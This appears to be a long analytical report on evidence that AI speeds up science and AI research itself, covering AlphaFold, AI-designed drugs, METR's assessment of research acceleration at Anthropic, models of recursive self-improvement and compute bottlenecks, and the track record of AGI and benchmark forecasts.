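The clearest success in natural science is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind neural network that predates today's chatbots. It predicts the complicated shape that a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, will fold into. Working out one such shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of newly measured proteins before the organisers reveal them. Its predictions were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements, and far better than those of every other entry.

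By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, while laboratories had measured about 200,000 in half a century. The contest in predicting protein shapes is unusually good evidence that AI sped up this work, because it shows how far behind the other methods were.

The effect on later research is less certain. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, found that scientists who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new experimental structures than others, but productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt new tools. AlphaFold also speeds up only one step. A protein's shape can help a chemist design a drug, but it doesn't show whether the drug will work.

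AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better algorithms. A language model proposes changes to a program, software scores each new version, and the model then proposes further changes to the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this kind, which dated from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

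Google already uses a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found, and says the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. But the method works only where software can score an answer quickly, and few experiments in biology or medicine meet that condition.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times described the dispute in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

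The two claims are compatible, because Claude could have contributed something new to work already well under way. But if the Copenhagen group's account is right, the group might soon have reached the same result without Claude, which would make this a poor example of AI speeding up discovery. Settling such a case requires knowing what the group had told the model and what the model added.

### Drugs designed with AI

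Clinical trials offer a better test, because a drug has to work in patients whoever designed it. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, succeeded. That is almost 90%, compared with a historical average of 40% to 65%. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, only four out of ten succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs.

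This suggests that AI has become good at designing molecules with suitable properties but not yet at choosing which biological process to target. But there are only ten phase 2 results, so the true success rate could be much higher or lower than 40%.

Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported a 71-patient trial of the drug in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 patients and the trial was designed mainly to test safety, so the result is promising but far from conclusive.

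Another drug, a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib, has gone further in testing. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two large phase 3 trials. Its designers combined simulations of molecular physics with machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition.

### Studies of science as a whole

Individual successes can't show whether science is speeding up in general. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI, including older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations and became research project leaders more than a year earlier.

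But the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by about 5%, and scientists who built on AI research engaged with each other's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data. If so, AI could help individual careers and speed up established fields while making unexpected discoveries rarer. The study can't establish how much of the difference AI caused, since ambitious scientists with large budgets may be more likely to both use AI and publish a lot.

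Language models have also made papers easier to write. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied about two million preprints (papers posted before peer review) in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025). Researchers who appeared to have started using a language model then posted about a third more papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more in biology and the social sciences. But among papers written with a language model, polished prose was no longer a sign of good work. The number of papers is therefore an even worse measure of discovery than before.

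One study that seemed to offer the missing causal evidence should be disregarded, because MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper's withdrawal. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described the introduction of an AI tool to 1,018 scientists at a materials company. He wrote that the company had given the tool to randomly chosen teams at different times, which would have made for a fair comparison, and that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Articles about AI and science written before MIT's announcement still contain these figures.

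Any speed-up from AI also has to overcome a long decline in research productivity, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues defined in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers working on it. Computer chips improved at a steady rate for decades, but maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years. If that decline continued, a tool that doubled every researcher's productivity would only return it to its level about 13 years earlier.

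### Why one fast step does not make a fast project

A research project has many steps, and AI may speed up only some of them. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 30% of a project ten times as fast, that part takes 3% of the original time. The other 70% takes as long as before, so the whole project takes 73% of the original time, making it only 1.37 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would be only 1.43 times as fast.

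| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Overall speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Improving the model therefore helps much less than widening the range of tasks. A one-off 1.37-fold gain would offset about six years of falling research productivity at Bloom's rate of decline.

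The formula assumes that the remaining steps stay the same, but AI could make some of them unnecessary, for example by predicting which experiments will fail. A team could also use the time it saves to run several projects at once, which would produce more discoveries without making any single project faster.

### Why mathematics escapes this more than medicine does

Almost all the work of proving a theorem can be done on a computer. A model can try thousands of arguments, and software can reject the bad ones without laboratory experiments or tests on patients. After Alpöge released his proof, one independent checker took 28 minutes to check the whole file, and another took less than four. People still take a long time to understand a proof, but other mathematicians can use a certified theorem before its proof is fully understood.

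In medicine, most of the development time goes into steps that AI can't shorten in this way. A trial has to follow patients for long enough to show a drug's benefits and side effects, however quickly the drug was designed. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from the search for a target to a molecule ready for preclinical testing. But the project was nearly six years old when the 71-patient trial was published, and larger trials still lay ahead. Suppose a typical drug takes five years to reach trials and another seven to get through them and win approval. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to 7.5, a speed-up of 1.6 times.

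AI could help medicine more by reducing the number of drugs that fail in trials. Only about 5% to 10% of drugs that enter trials reach the market. Jayatunga and colleagues calculated that this would rise to between 9% and 18% if AI-discovered molecules kept up their early success rates. The same number of trials would then produce almost twice as many useful drugs, even if trials took just as long. Most of that gain comes from the high success rate in phase 1, so it would disappear if these molecules passed their safety tests but then failed more often in later trials.

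## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI research is more like mathematics than medicine, because researchers do almost all of it on computers. But they have to test many of their ideas in training runs, which take time and a lot of compute. If AI did more of this research, each generation of systems could help build the next one sooner, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Mild feedback of this kind would help make up for slower growth in chips, data and money, while strong feedback would speed up progress even if none of those grew any faster. The best evidence suggests that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, and that AI accounts for most of the change. It is much less certain that the feedback could keep accelerating progress on its own.

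### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They also saw internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and the test scores of unreleased models. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work.

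METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project share this judgement, but there was disagreement among them.

Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

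The interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the estimate may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

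The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Without the newest data, the figure was about 1.7, according to the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) for Haiku 5.5. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, though thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue this.

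### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This weakens the main alternative explanation for Mythos Preview's high scores, that Anthropic had just trained a much larger model.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said AI mostly helps researchers and rarely contributes anything entirely by itself, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

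The 80% refers to the increase in pace. If the old pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without it Anthropic would progress at a pace of 1.2. On this reading, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it is not confident that it has found them all.

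METR also says its main estimate may be too low if recent increases in some growth rates continue, or if Anthropic automates more of its research. It says the estimate may be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The index also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so a doubled pace on those tasks may not mean a doubled pace in management or nursing.

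### What Anthropic redacted, and what it had said before

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The deletions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding most relevant to what happens next. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

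Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts many of METR's conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the deleted details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to speed up too. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

Anthropic's earlier statements were more cautious. In its public risk report in August, it said AI had significantly increased research speed, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. It concluded that the public version "overall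 understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

Anthropic and METR disagree less than they appear to, because they used different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it would achieve without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's present pace with its past pace. Under Anthropic's definition, METR's figures imply a speedup factor of about 1.7, which is still below two.

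The difference still matters for safety because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thinks they may already have crossed that threshold.

### What Anthropic measures itself

Anthropic has published several figures of its own. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast a year later. Nobody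 has audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic also says that each engineer now adds eight times as much code as in earlier years, but it warns in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies that researchers achieve more than twice as much. In a simple version of the argument, coding makes up a third of research and research output rises as the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives twice the output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, so the gain would be smaller if AI wrote longer code to do the same job. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

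In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This comes closer to measuring automation than counting lines of code does. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how those models rate could be mistaken for a change in how much Claude does.

The largest figures come from informal polls of Anthropic's staff. Those who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff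 survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

Employees could be answering sincerely even if the overall pace of research has only doubled, because they may mainly be thinking of the work that they hand to AI. By the bottleneck formula for research projects, a company that worked 12 times as fast on 55% of its research, and no faster on the rest, would be only twice as fast overall.

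Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition for such claims. Under it, a fourfold gain means that AI is as useful to the company as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. The article describes it as very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. It predates METR's report, whose figures don't contradict it.

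### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every eight hours that people worked. In June the agents had been doing less work than people. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the tenth of researchers who used it most were each using at least $23,000.

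These figures measure how much researchers use agents, but not how much the agents achieve. OpenAI came closer to measuring that when it asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, when asked separately about compute, 30% of the team's compute. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is rough because the question was hypothetical, but it is far below the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported.

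Agents are also much better at some parts of the work than others. The table below shows OpenAI's estimates of how often they succeed without help. The middle three rows come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
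| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that their work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix. Few of the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave to agents involved high-level planning.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found a similar weakness in two case studies. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions from unpublished papers. They did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic has released stronger models since July. Still, the cases suggest that writing and running code may no longer be the hardest part of AI research to automate.

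OpenAI's progress in pretraining has sped up as well. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, reports the loss of the company's models on a fixed set of text and code that they had not trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the latest models, and it began to fall much more steeply in 2026. But OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

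The curve may be less reliable than it looks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which affects the loss. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Even if the curve is accurate, OpenAI's explanation is a reason not to treat every acceleration as a sign of recursive self-improvement.

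### Why self-reports can mislead

A randomised trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own productivity. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

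This result is a poor guide to how useful AI is now, because the tools have improved so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, paying $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150. It found that fewer and fewer people were willing to work without AI.

The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although neither result ruled out a slowdown. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the new data unreliable. The people who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to work without it, so their absence from the experiment makes the gain look smaller. It is also hard to time someone who has several agents working at once.

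The first trial is therefore a good reason to distrust the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's polls, but not to think that AI still slows programmers down. This problem affects METR's estimate for Anthropic less because that estimate starts from the models' test scores.

### When the loop would accelerate by itself

A simple model shows what it would take for AI to keep speeding up its own development. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. The software's efficiency is how much useful work it gets from each chip. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research.

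Improvements also become harder to find. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. The outcome depends on whether r is above or below 1.

- If r is 2, one doubling of efficiency needs only 1.41 times as much research as the previous doubling did. The AI now works twice as fast, so it finishes in 0.71 times the time.
- If r is 0.5, one doubling of efficiency needs four times as much research as the previous one. The AI still works only twice as fast, so it takes twice as long.

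In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first takes six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| All four | 15 months | 24 months | 90 months |

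Progress accelerates by itself only if r is above 1. At r = 2, the model implies infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. That is impossible, so something outside the model would have to stop the acceleration before then.

Even with r below 1, the feedback would make efficiency improve faster, though it wouldn't keep raising the pace forever. Suppose r is 0.5 and the compute available for research doubles every year. If AI does all the research, efficiency would eventually double every year, compared with every two years if better software didn't add to the research effort.

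Nobody knows what r is for AI research. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that it was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Their estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1, with wide margins of error.

METR's finding doesn't settle the matter either. When AI first takes over part of the research, total research effort jumps, so progress speeds up whether r is high or low. One doubling of the pace could therefore come from a loop that sustains itself or from a one-off boost that later fades. thezvi takes METR's result to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop would be a pace that kept rising after AI had taken over most of the research, without faster growth in compute.

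### The compute bottleneck

One assumption in the model is that more AI labour always means more research. Sceptics object that researchers also need chips to run experiments. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, a hundred times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips will spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Suppose that with a fixed number of chips, research effort grows only as the square root of the AI labour available. An r of 1.5 would then be too low for progress to accelerate. Each doubling of efficiency would take 12% longer than the last, whereas without this bottleneck it would take 21% less time.

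One reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones. More efficient software also makes each experiment cheaper. But the benefits of some methods appear only at the scale of the largest models, where experiments get more expensive as the models grow.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. In one version of their analysis, labour could replace compute fairly easily. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, it could hardly replace compute at all.

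METR later saw no sign that compute for experiments would prevent further progress at Anthropic within a year. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as other constraints disappear. Both views can be right, because a bottleneck that is a year or more away can still cut the loop's acceleration short.

### Naam's objections

The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that AI is anywhere near rapidly accelerating its own development. He first argued this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, before METR's report, when he read OpenAI's data on real research tasks as showing no improvement. OpenAI's later figures weaken that reading, since they show its agents' success rate on two- to four-hour tasks doubling between March and October.

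Naam's later essay, published after METR's report, makes a stronger objection. In data from OpenAI and Google, he finds that agents do far worse on real work than benchmark trends imply. If so, they may speed up AI research much less than their scores suggest, because that research is messy too. He uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less detail than OpenAI.

His evidence counts most against the idea that agents will soon run the whole research process by themselves. It counts less against METR's estimate, because the speed-up METR found came mainly from people using AI as an assistant, which can save a researcher a lot of time even if she has to check its work and redo some of it.

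## What do forecasters expect, and how well have they done so far?

Forecasters' central estimates for when AI will match or outperform people range from 2027 to 2098, depending largely on what they were asked. Most forecasters have underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise. Today's forecasts of when AI will broadly outperform people can't be scored yet, and the older ones whose dates have passed were too early.

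### Current forecasts

AI Impacts published its latest survey of AI researchers in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, when reasoning models had only just appeared. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and analysed 1,580 responses.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. The Metaculus dates below come from its list of AGI questions in late July 2026. The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027.

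| Forecasters | When they answered | What would have to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
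| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | The first "general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | AI researchers alone are worth more to a company than the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 |

The date by which AI researchers expect AI to outperform people at every task hardly changed at first, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in the 2022 survey. It then dropped to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and to 2042 in the latest survey.

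### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which are 56 years apart, to get a date between them. It also recommends showing the range covered by the middle half of respondents, because a single date doesn't show how much they disagree.

The LEAP dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Under that assumption, the experts gave a 50% chance of agreement by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance is therefore about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065. It passes 50% around 2057, seven years after the date in the table. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions.

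LEAP forecasters also have to predict one another's judgements. A forecaster who expects the rest of the panel to be slow to recognise AGI should give a later date than the one they expect for AGI itself. Questions like this are easy to misreport. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics found that it had described one incorrectly.

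Forecasting questions differ in whether they cover all feasible AI systems or only those people can buy. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a system that nobody uses would still count. LEAP counts only commercially available systems and limits what they may cost.

Metaculus's two questions differ mainly in difficulty. The "weakly general" system has to pass a set of tests that includes a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The "general" system must also pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify the AI, and assemble a complicated model car. Assembling the car requires robotics, where AI is much weaker, so the October 2032 date is partly a forecast about robots.

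### Forecasts since METR's November report

Most of the dates in the table were forecast before METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days after METR published that estimate, the AI Futures Project updated its forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

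The group's August forecast was for an easier milestone, an "automated coder" so good that a company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple way to estimate when it will arrive. If U is how many times faster AI makes programmers, U − 1 is the gain over working without AI. They assume that this gain doubles at a steady rate:

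months remaining = doubling time × log₂((U at the milestone − 1) / (U today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thought that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these assumptions, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

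The date depends heavily on the inputs. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after some adjustment, the date would be November 2027. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date would be May 2029 with the five-month doubling time. The three authors' overall medians, which also draw on other methods, were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

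The November update relies most on METR's report, which the group takes to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast with AI. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The group then kept the model but looked only at the simulated futures that matched that speedup. In half of those, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027.

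This method is risky because it selects unusually fast futures from a model that had just made a poor prediction. If METR's figure is too high, that error directly affects the forecast. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, which makes the result less dependent on one model. But most of them use Anthropic's data, and two rely on the automation ratings and staff surveys that may exaggerate how much AI helps.

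Other forecasters moved less. thezvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who worry about AI takeover, few predict catastrophe within months, and most expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

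### Do experts think scaling is enough?

In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, 52.4% of researchers thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough, according to Playtech.

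These results are weaker evidence for a fundamental limit than they seem. The meaning of "current approaches" changes over time, and it isn't clear whether everyone who answered the AAAI survey counted reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough may also expect one soon. In the Cybernews survey, 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% held that view and also thought that AGI needs a breakthrough. Only 3.9% thought AGI was impossible. Yoshua Bengio's position, that a stall is possible but unlikely, is compatible with most of these answers.

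### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022, close to the score they had expected three years later.

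The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and AI experts had put it at 8.6%.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Result |
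|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score by June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best MMLU score by June 2022 | 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy on images altered to fool a network, by June 2022 | 2021 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Olympiad gold, superforecasters | 2022 | 2035 | 2025 |
| Olympiad gold, experts | 2022 | 2030 | 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, LEAP experts | 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

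The altered images are the exception in the table. Making networks hard to fool was more difficult than forecasters expected, so they have sometimes overestimated progress as well as underestimated it.

The last row comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview achieved most of the predicted increase before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

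The LEAP panel's forecasts have also been too slow on at least one important discovery. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If Alpöge's account of Claude's part in the Riemann proof is right, AI did this in 2026. The experts evidently didn't expect it within a year or so, though one early result can't show that 60% was wrong.

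Forecasters who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow, although critics at the time accused him of believing company hype.

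Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that the underestimates are largest for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. Its author had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now seem to be about 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, however, horizons are only a half to a third as long as on METR's. Correcting every forecast by the size of the error on easy-to-check tasks would therefore overestimate progress on ordinary work.

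### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026, they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70% to 90%.

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% grade mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up that AI gave to research, which drives the scenario, was at the time only 17% of the predicted amount. Since METR's report, the scenario's writers have put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large reversal within nine months suggests that the early estimates, the latest one, or both were poor.

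The group's dates have also moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August it was November 2027. Revising a forecast as evidence arrives is good practice, but swings of several years show that the evidence does little to narrow down the date.

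Company leaders' predictions have tended to be too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, counts one success and four failures among five prominent predictions it considers settled. The success was the Olympiad gold medal. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's prediction that it would write 90% of code that year. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its success rate isn't representative.

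Some of these failed predictions were close. Amodei's figure was roughly right for his own company by May 2026, when Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code. This fits a rule of thumb that Todd suggests, which is that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it is likely to take six to 18 months.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

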